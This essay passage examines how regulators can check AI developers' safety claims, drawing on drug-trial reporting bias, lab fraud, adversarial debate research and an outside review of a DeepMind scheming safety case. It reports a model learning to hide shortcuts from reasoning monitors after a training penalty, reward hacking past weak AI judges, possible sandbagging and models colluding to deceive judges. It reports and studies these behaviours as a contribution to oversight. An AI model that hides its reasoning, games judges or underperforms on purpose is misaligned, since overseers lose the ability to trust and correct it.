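The FDA had the better record because companies must send it their plans before a trial starts. That stops them from hiding the trial from the agency or switching its main measure of success afterwards, as Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in a follow-up paper with the same title. Doctors had no comparable list of trials for most of the period. The 22 missing trials don't prove that companies concealed them all, since journals may have rejected some, and the 2008 study could not separate the two explanations. Either way, the FDA knew about trials that doctors could not see. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found biased reporting of around 50 different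 treatments, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

Doctors later got something closer to the FDA's list. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner's group then examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results overstated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' true effect on that scale was 0.24.

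Registration probably contributed to the improvement, but the evidence is modest. The newer drugs had only 15 negative trials, and lawsuits and bad publicity were pushing companies in the same direction. The improvement also varied a lot between drugs. For vilazodone, journals published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones. Turner and colleagues note that enforcement of the 2007 law was so lax that more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected.

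### Choosing a method that flatters the product

A company can report every trial and still mislead its readers through its choice of method. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine failed when the FDA analysed them separately. The published article combined them, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a statistically significant benefit. When Turner's group combined the same trials using the original method, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The significant result therefore depended on the change of method, which the article's summary did not disclose.

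*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes similar choices. Published analyses of antidepressants often left out patients who quit, some of them because the drug wasn't working or was making them ill. Some reports recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", or counted these patients only as dropouts.

Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, shows how much can depend on such choices. Its manufacturer, Merck, hoped to prove that it caused fewer stomach problems than older drugs. A trial called VIGOR compared it with the painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients. The journal article, published in 2000, counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the cutoff date for counting them, which was about a month before the cutoff for stomach problems.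 In 2005, the journal's editors published an expression of concern about the omission. The academics who wrote the article replied that the trial's organisers had set the date in advance.

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could slow Alzheimer's disease. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, two researchers who studied company documents that emerged in litigation, reported in 2008 that Merck had analysed deaths in these trials in April 2001. The company counted everyone who had entered the trials and found that patients on Vioxx were dying at about three times the rate of those on placebo. The safety update it sent to the FDA that July used a different method, which counted mainly deaths that occurred while patients were on treatment, and reported 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Both methods are legitimate, but the first gave a much more alarming result. Merck rejected the researchers'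 criticism. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx as among those on placebo. By then some 20 million Americans had taken the drug.

Better disclosure would have helped, but it would not have been enough. The FDA knew about all 20 of the VIGOR heart attacks by early 2001 but did not change the drug's label until April 2002, partly because of a real scientific dispute over whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

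### Falsified tests and buried findings

Registration and full reporting are no use if the results are invented. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest firms testing drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for American manufacturers. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, noticed problems in the firm's report on rats given naproxen. Inspectors who then visited the laboratory found that staff had fabricated data, replaced dead animals without recording it, and let carcasses decompose before anyone could examine them. American and Canadian officials later checked the firm's main pesticide studies and found roughly three-quarters invalid. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

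The FDA responded with rules on *good laboratory practice*, which took effect in 1979, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted similar ones. A laboratory must write a plan before each study begins and put a named scientist in charge. It must keep the raw data and specimens, and anyone who changes a record must sign and date the change without erasing the original. A quality unit, independent of the people running the study, checks the work, and government inspectors can visit.

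These rules let an inspector check a study even if the inspector could not design a better one. If the rules had covered the example filing, the inspector could have picked ten of the 300 attempts and asked to see the full record of each. But the rules do little to ensure that a study addresses the right question, so a laboratory can follow all of them and still test the wrong dose.

The history of PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon, shows how a company can withhold findings despite a legal duty to report them. Since 1976, US law has required chemical companies to tell the EPA promptly about evidence of a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, told it that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont looked at the babies of seven of its workers and found that two had eye or face defects. Its tests also showed that the chemical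 had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. By 1984 DuPont had found PFOA in tap water near its factory in West Virginia.

The EPA learned of these findings only in 2001, 20 years later, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying, sent it documents he had obtained by suing DuPont. In 2005 the company, which had annual sales of more than $25 billion, agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. Seven births are far too few to prove that PFOA caused the defects, but the law required companies to report evidence of risk, not proof. The agency had no way of knowing that the evidence existed, which is Dye's problem.

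### Google's training error

AI developers can also know things about their models that outside testers are unlikely to find. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, such as taking shortcuts that make a program pass its tests without doing its job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while continuing to take them.

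Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, LessWrong forum post). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

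An outside team testing Google's released models probably would not have discovered any of this, because it would not have had the model from the small run or the versions from the beginning and end of training that Google compared. A tester with only the final version would have seen less talk of shortcuts in its reasoning and might well have found that reassuring.

Google deserves credit for publishing the error, but a competitor that has reported no such error may have avoided it, made it without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet. Outside reviewers mostly have to trust the company on such points, as the evaluator METR trusted Anthropic's good faith when reviewing its risk report.

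Once one company has disclosed a problem, even an agency with few experts can ask all the others about it. For example, it can ask, "Has any penalty in training acted on the model's written reasoning, and how did you check?" A company must then answer yes or no, or admit that it has not checked. It can still lie, but it can no longer stay silent and let the agency assume there was nothing to report. The AI Office already has the power to demand information from developers, and it could draft this question from Google's report in an afternoon.

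### Disclosing what counts as safe

A company could answer every such question truthfully without revealing the judgments behind its conclusions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes that developers disclose these judgments separately. They include what a developer means by "safe", what it accepts as a conclusive test, and when it stops testing. Better science can inform these decisions but can't settle them, yet developers often present them as technical details.

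One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's capability tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, which left unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was capable but unwilling. If a model completed 30 of 100 tasks, failed 30 and refused 40, OpenAI's rule would give it a score of 70%, while counting refusals as failures would give it 30%. OpenAI disclosed its rule, which is the cautious choice, but did not explain in its report that the choice was between risking an overestimate of the model's abilities and risking an underestimate. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's own alignment as the main protection.

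Under the proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the steps in a model's life where such decisions arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would state what they decided at each step and why. The Office could compare their answers and ask a company why it differed from the rest, but it would not tell developers what to decide. The EU code already requires developers to justify how much risk they accept, but Martino Lena argues that it leaves them too much freedom over which decisions to disclose and how fully.

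For the example filing, this would mean explaining whether a partial answer to a dangerous request counts as a successful attack, how many successes would have stopped the release, and why the company stopped at 300. An official can see that "we ran out of time" is a worse answer than "we had planned 300 from the start" without being able to attack a model.

The proposal would do nothing about withheld or falsified results, and developers may learn to answer in phrases that commit them to nothing. The Office would also have to keep the list short enough for its small staff to read the answers. Even so, stating a decision takes a company very little effort, and it can't easily change the decision later without somebody noticing.

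### Which remedies carry over to AI

Record-keeping rules transfer best. Software can log every attempt in a test automatically, which a laboratory technician with a notebook can't do. A developer can also send the agency a digital fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If the agency later asks for the logs, it can check them against the code to see whether anyone has edited them since. The fingerprint doesn't show that the original logs were accurate, so inspectors would still need to watch some tests or repeat them.

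Advance registration transfers less well to AI, because AI tests take little time or money. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and months of work, so it is difficult to hide. A developer can run 300 automated attacks in an afternoon, see the results, and then register the same attacks as a formal test. If a company that runs thousands of tests had to register every one, the agency would receive more entries than it could review. A more practical rule would cover only the tests that a safety claim relies on, and require a named executive to sign a list of all earlier tests of the same safeguard. Employees would know if the list was false, and California's whistleblower protections would give them some protection if they reported it.

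A duty to report worrying findings would also be worth copying, though the PFOA case shows the danger of relying on it. The incident-reporting rules in California and New York resemble the chemical law, but they mostly cover things that have already gone wrong. An AI version of the duty would need to cover internal findings like DuPont's study of its workers' babies and Google's analysis of its training run, with penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size. Agencies can also penalize companies for missing evidence, as Europe's chemicals law does by barring the sale of substances that lack required data.

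Rules about method are the hardest to transfer to AI. A drug regulator can insist that a company count every patient who entered a trial, because statisticians broadly agree on why that matters. AI evaluators have few such settled conventions. For example, they are still working out how to interpret a good result from a model that may have recognised the test. Until they agree on more, an agency can require developers to disclose their choices of method but will often struggle to say which choice was right.

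Continued study after a product goes on sale can reveal risks that the developer hasn't noticed. The danger of Vioxx became clear this way. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that outsiders didn't know this when it came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Regulators could require developers to run important new tests on models already in use and to report the results even if they are unflattering.

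## When opposing experts help a less expert judge

A regulator doesn't have to find every weak point in a submission itself if it can hear from an expert who wants the submission to fail. In court, for example, jurors who have never studied DNA decide cases that depend on it after hearing an expert for each side challenge the other's evidence.

Suppose an official who has never attacked a model is reading the example filing. A critic who has read the testers' logs tells the official that 240 of the 300 attempts used the same trick in different words. The official opens 20 logs at random, finds the trick in most of them, and asks the company to explain. The official probably wouldn't have spotted the pattern alone, but could confirm it in an hour.

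### What the argument assumes

The critic can help in this way only if four things are true:

1. The critic has the relevant facts. A critic who had only the filing could say that the attempts might have been repetitive, and the company could reply that they were not.
2. The official can check a claim once the critic has made it. Anyone can compare 20 logs. If the critic had said that the testers lacked imagination, the official would have had nothing to look up.
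3. The critic gains from winning. Reading 300 logs is tedious, and a critic who hopes to work for the company one day might prefer to find nothing.
4. The official can tell a good objection from a bad one. The company might answer that real attackers also reuse one trick, and the official has to decide whether that rescues its claim.

The critic can be biased, because the company has the facts and the motive to expose any exaggeration. Three economic models describe when this rivalry works better than trusting one party or sending a neutral investigator.

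### Competing parties, paid advocates and the meaning of silence

A sceptical regulator can sometimes make a lone developer disclose everything by assuming that anything it withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a less sophisticated decision-maker could do as well. Suppose a developer has ten findings about its safeguards, six reassuring and four worrying, and files only the six. A trusting official approves the model. If a rival company also knows all ten findings and would gain from a refusal, it files the other four, and the official sees all ten without having to guess what the developer left out.

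As in Milgrom's earlier work, the parties can conceal facts but can't invent them. The result also depends on someone gaining from the disclosure of each fact. If the rival's own safeguards have the same weakness, neither company will disclose it. If the rival knows only one of the four worrying findings, the official sees seven of the ten and may wrongly believe the two sides have covered everything.

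*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) focuses on the effort needed to find evidence. In a simple version of its model, an agency plans to release an AI model with restrictions. Evidence that the safeguards are strong would make it lift the restrictions, and evidence that they are weak would make it block the release. If it receives both, they cancel out and the restrictions stay. Searching for either kind takes £10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The agency can't see how hard anyone searched, so it pays a bonus that depends on its final decision.

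A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the evidence changes the agency's plan. Searching for one kind of evidence gives a 40% chance of earning it. Searching for both kinds gives a 48% chance, because the plan changes only if the investigator finds exactly one kind (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search costs £10,000 and raises the chance by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £125,000 to make it worthwhile. At that level, the agency pays an average of £60,000.

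Two advocates cost the agency less than the neutral investigator. The agency pays an advocate only if the decision goes that advocate's way, which happens when that advocate finds evidence and the other doesn't. Each has a 24% chance of this, so a bonus of about £42,000 is enough to make each one search, and the agency pays the two of them a total of £20,000 on average for the same work. The neutral investigator costs more because a successful second search can cancel out the first.

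Public agencies can rarely pay reviewers according to the verdict. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that, without such payment, an adviser may search less because an opponent is also searching, so a decision-maker can sometimes do better with one biased adviser than with two. The model in *Partisan Advocates* is more favourable to using partisans, who cost less than impartial advisers even when advisers can be paid for the information they provide as well as for the decision.

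*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares hearing two opposing parties with conducting a neutral investigation. Hearing the parties was better even when the investigator was, on average, as well informed as they were. The advantage comes from what an official can infer when neither party proves anything.

For a simplified example, assume that safeguards are equally likely to hold or fail. When they hold, the developer can prove it 90% of the time. When they fail, a critic can prove it 30% of the time. A neutral investigator learns the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two. The investigator guesses in the other 40% of cases and is wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases.

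An official who hears both parties can rule against the developer whenever neither has proof, since a developer with good safeguards could probably have proved that they work. That ruling is wrong only when the safeguards work but the developer can't prove it, which happens in 5% of cases. But the official has to know which party is better informed, because an official who ruled for the developer whenever proof was missing would be wrong in 35% of cases, more often than the investigator would be.

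Other economists have found limits to these advantages. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, concluded that neither system is always better, because opposing parties know more but show only their most favourable evidence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, point out that the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate. Any frontier developer can outspend almost anyone likely to oppose it, so an agency may have to fund the critic.

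### Debate experiments with hidden stories

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using *debate* to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable person or model decides between them. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not read the story but could question the debaters and see short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. With only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer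 half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

With a single adviser, about half of the judges' mistakes happened because they could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, by contrast, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the debater, it argued poorly, and judges did no better with two advisers than with one.

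AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar stories, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, 78% with one AI adviser and 60% without help. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when both debaters became more persuasive but fell when a lone adviser did. A regulator that hears only from a developer's advocates might therefore judge less accurately as those advocates become more persuasive.

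*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks where only the debaters normally saw a text, judges did best when they could read it themselves. Much of the benefit in the early experiments seems to have come from debaters passing on information the judge lacked.

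### Debate on real claims

Newer experiments have used claims about the real world, on which judges already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63% to 70%, while it fell slightly with a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, and a single adviser again made no significant difference.

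| Study, with human judges | Subject | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden stories | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Adding an opposing expert raised judges' accuracy by about ten percentage points in each study, although the designs differ too much for an exact comparison. Overall accuracy varied much more between studies. On unfamiliar science, judges were still wrong about four times in ten after a debate, which would be a poor record for an agency deciding whether a model is safe. The experiments also made the lone adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. If most safety submissions are sound, a regulator who believes the developer will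 usually be right, and a critic will make a difference less often than in these experiments.

Replacing the official with an AI judge does not reliably help. Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges started without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It didn't significantly improve any other judge's accuracy, and it made one small model much less accurate.

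*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The researchers tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them.

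Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is consistent with the argument's assumptions about the critic and the judge. The procedure could also be short, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and later rounds of reply made no measurable difference.

Style and speaking order can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, faulty logic, extra length or an early claim that it kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right, and only 30% of participants identified that side. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Speaking order mattered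 more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Critics can learn to exploit these weaknesses too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model gradually learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected an answer, kept the judge reliable for much longer. In early trials, however, the critic won on almost every question by writing at great length, until the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words.

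An agency could limit the length of both sides' arguments and have two officials read them in opposite orders. It could also require officials to record which piece of evidence decided the matter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. The gap may only mean that careful people look at physical evidence, but the requirement would add almost no work for an agency.

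### How closely stories resemble safety claims

In the story experiments, both debaters had read the whole story, which contained the answer, and the judge could rely on the quotations. Some questions about the example filing are similar because the logs would contain the answers. These include who the testers were, how long they had, and how many attempts repeated the same trick. A non-expert official who hears both sides can probably judge such points well.

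The filing's conclusion, that the safeguards hold, is harder to judge because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. No document contains the answer, so a critic can't settle the question by quoting a passage. The critic can show that the evidence is weaker than it looks or find an attack that works. If the critic does neither, the official still doesn't know whether the safeguards are strong or the critic lacked the skill to find a flaw.

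Safety arguments can also be far longer than arguments about a short story. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which people debated tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could confidently say which step was wrong, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Debates about stories didn't have this problem, but it might arise in a safety case that uses test results to support an estimate of a one in ten million chance of disaster.

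### Assigned critics and people who really disagree

An agency that can't find a real opponent may ask one of its staff to play devil's advocate, which is better than hearing no opposition. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than role-played disagreement. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to think of more and better solutions. In a related experiment by Nemeth's group, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may have found it easy to dismiss objections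 from someone who was only doing a job.

These experiments measured how people in small groups think, not how often an official reaches the right verdict. Most debaters in the debate experiments could not choose their side, so those experiments show that assigned opponents can still help when there is evidence to find. A staff member assigned to attack the example filing could find the 240 repeated attempts as well as a true sceptic could, if given enough time and some credit for finding problems.

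But the official learns nothing from the mere fact that an assigned critic objects, because the critic would have objected to any filing. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting their critic agree with the proposed answer. An agency could likewise ask its reviewer to look for serious faults and let the reviewer report finding none.

### Team B

Sincere dissenters can be badly wrong, as the CIA found in 1976. Critics had complained that its yearly estimates underrated the Soviet nuclear threat, so its director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts study the same secret evidence and write competing reports. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels, on missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led the third, and most of its members already believed the CIA was too complacent.

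Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and thought they could win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, a political scientist who studied the panel's report after the government declassified it. The panel also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, although it found no evidence that the navy had one.

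The CIA had also overestimated the threat. An internal review in 1989 found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The agency needed an opponent who would argue that the threat was smaller than it believed, but it had appointed one who argued the opposite.

Team B had access to the facts and strongly wanted to win, but its main claims were about what Soviet leaders intended, which nobody could check at the time. Outsiders can eventually check a claim about the number of bombers by counting them. The two technical panels dealt with questions that evidence could settle more easily, and they caused much less controversy. The choice of members also made things worse, and a Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel on strategic aims represented only one segment of opinion.

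An AI agency could make the same mistake by choosing only critics who think every frontier model is too dangerous to release. It could also ask them the wrong question, such as whether the model would deceive its developers if it could. That encourages them to speculate about intentions, much as Pipes's panel speculated about Soviet leaders. A better question is whether the 300 logs support the filing's description of them, because the official can check the answer.

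### An opponent with access to the facts

AI review most often lacks an opponent with access to the facts. Team B could read the CIA's secret files, but outside critics of a safety submission usually have only what the developer has published. That may be enough to find gaps in the submission's reasoning, but not to show, for example, that 240 attempts all used the same trick.

Defence lawyers face a similar problem when prosecutors rely on forensic software. The public defenders in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) had to get past barriers created by the software's developers and users, then persuade judges and jurors who tended to trust the technology. One defender found it harder to get judges to recognise reliability problems in a newer program because it was more complex. Opponents have trouble forming specific objections without access to the software, and non-expert judges have little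 reason to take vague ones seriously.

The people who know most about a submission have reasons not to attack it. The developer's staff have seen the logs, but the company pays them. Rival developers know which weaknesses to look for and might gain from a refusal, but the company won't want them to see its records, and their own systems may have the same weaknesses. Debate researchers solve the problem of finding an equally informed opponent by having the same AI model argue both sides. A regulator could try this with the model under review, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

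Agencies can also give a critic the missing facts. The AI Office could appoint a critic as one of its independent experts, bound by a duty of confidentiality, and require the developer to hand over all 300 logs. Its British and American counterparts would need the developer's consent.

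## Testing the written argument for gaps

A critic who has only the published submission can still check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. Safety engineers in older industries have developed methods for this, and outside reviewers have now tried them on AI. One team examined a Google DeepMind safety case with little besides the document. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material, and its reviews give some idea of what a critic with only the document would miss.

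### Taking the example filing apart

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is what the company offers in support of it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The example filing has one claim, that the safeguards hold, and one piece of evidence, the 300 failed attempts. The company offers no argument, so a reviewer has to write down what it must be assuming:

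1. The testers attacked the same model, with the same safeguards, that the company will release.
2. They were at least as skilled and persistent as the people who will attack it later.
3. Their attempts covered the main kinds of attack.
4. Somebody counted the successes correctly.
5. 300 attempts are enough.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if the company left it unanswered. "The testers may never have attacked a model before" is a defeater for the second assumption, and the company could answer it with a page about the testers' experience. "The testing looks thin" is too vague to be a defeater, because nobody could say what would answer it.

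Some defeaters count against the claim itself, such as a published attack that works. Others undermine the evidence, such as logs showing that 40 attempts crashed before they reached the model. Reviewers who have only the document will rarely find either kind. They are much better placed to find faults in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, because the company has to include that reasoning in the document.

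Regulators can partly check the fifth assumption with arithmetic. Suppose the 300 attempts are a fair sample of the attacks the model will face. As the example of the 20 testing rounds showed, even if one attack in 100 works, there is about a 5% chance that a round will have no successes. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than one attack in 100 gets through. If real attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, up to 100 could still succeed.

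The result is weaker if 240 of the attempts repeated one trick, because the testers then tried closer to 61 different attacks. The limit rises from 1% to about 5%, or nearly 500 successes a month. An official can do this calculation without knowing how any of the attacks work.

The company can respond to a defeater by producing more evidence, narrowing its claim, or accepting the doubt and estimating how much risk it leaves. For example, it might narrow "the safeguards hold" to "the safeguards stopped 61 kinds of attack by five contractors in one week". The narrower claim is much easier to believe, but it may no longer justify releasing the model.

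Reviewers can also combine their doubts into a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. For the example filing, it might run as follows. Four-fifths of the attempts used the same trick, so they provide little evidence about other attacks. The company does not describe the testers' skills, so they may have failed because they were inexperienced. Even on the most favourable reading, one attack in 100 could succeed, and the company does not explain why that would be acceptable. The company has therefore not shown that the safeguards hold.

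A counter-case is more useful to an official than a long list of doubts because it shows which doubts matter to the decision. It doesn't have to prove that the safeguards are weak.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

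The company's whole case depends on the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. If it does, the company only has to show that the model lacks one of them. But if a model could cause severe harm without one of the abilities, the lack of that ability would not be reassuring.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people tested this argument, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. On the advice of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the safety case authors' natural wish to confirm that it was. Each reviewer read the case alone before discussing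 it, so that they would not all fix on the same problems.

The reviewers soon found that they could not tell what the company was claiming, because it had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the judgment to society. The reviewers had to define the term themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

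The company had also limited its case to "internal deployment" without explaining what that covered. It could mean a few research teams, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search and Android. It was also unclear whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and software around it. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to make a decision or had written it as research.

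The reviewers next examined the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind based this claim on a comparison with humans, who it argued cannot cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

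They found two counter-examples in recent software failures, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

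Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike example meets their definition of severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, while the safety case concerned deliberate scheming. Google DeepMind could reword its premise to exclude accidents, but it would then need evidence for the new version. The counter-examples show that the premise is false as written, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous.

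### How far the test results supported the claims

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. In the example filing, how strongly the results support the claim depends on the testers' skill. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks that strong and weak safeguards are equally likely, and that there is a 95% chance that all 300 attempts would fail against strong ones. If skilled testers would have only a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts against weak safeguards, a clean result from them raises the reviewer's confidence in strong safeguards from 50% to 95%. If unskilled testers would have a 60% chance of failing all 300 against weak safeguards, the same result raises it only to 61%.

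Barrett and colleagues rated Google DeepMind's evidence in words rather than numbers, because numbers would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claims, such as that the model did not reliably show stealth at the level of top humans on the company's own tasks. They found only weak support for the broader claims that the model lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. The two reviewers who did the rating found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings themselves were not directly useful.

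The team wrote three counter-cases against the parts of the argument that carried the most weight:

- **The tests.** They covered few situations, overlapped with one another, and did not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose. More fundamentally, the company inferred the absence of a dangerous ability from the model's behaviour on particular tasks.
- **Human oversight.** The company relied on oversight without specifying what it consisted of in practice, and its comparison between AI systems and employees was weak because the two work at such different speeds and scales.
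- **Evidence about the product alone.** Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the organisation and the process that produced the product. Google DeepMind offered test results for one model at one time.

These findings took very different kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge needed | Findings |
|---|---|
| Careful reading | "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" have no clear definition; a key premise lacks the promised examples; the company lists doubts without estimating the risk they leave |
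| Safety engineering | No description of the whole system and its surroundings; no analysis of how much rigour the hazards call for; nothing about the company's processes; the CrowdStrike counter-example |
| AI expertise | The tests are narrow and overlap; poor results on them may not carry over to real use; the model may have underperformed on purpose; cited research supports only a weaker claim about situational awareness |

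A careful official with no technical training could probably have found the undefined terms and the missing examples. Many engineers who have certified aircraft or medical devices could have found the gaps in the second row. The review can't confirm this, because its team included specialists in machine learning and safety assurance, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Still, fewer than half the findings in the table depend on knowing how language models work.

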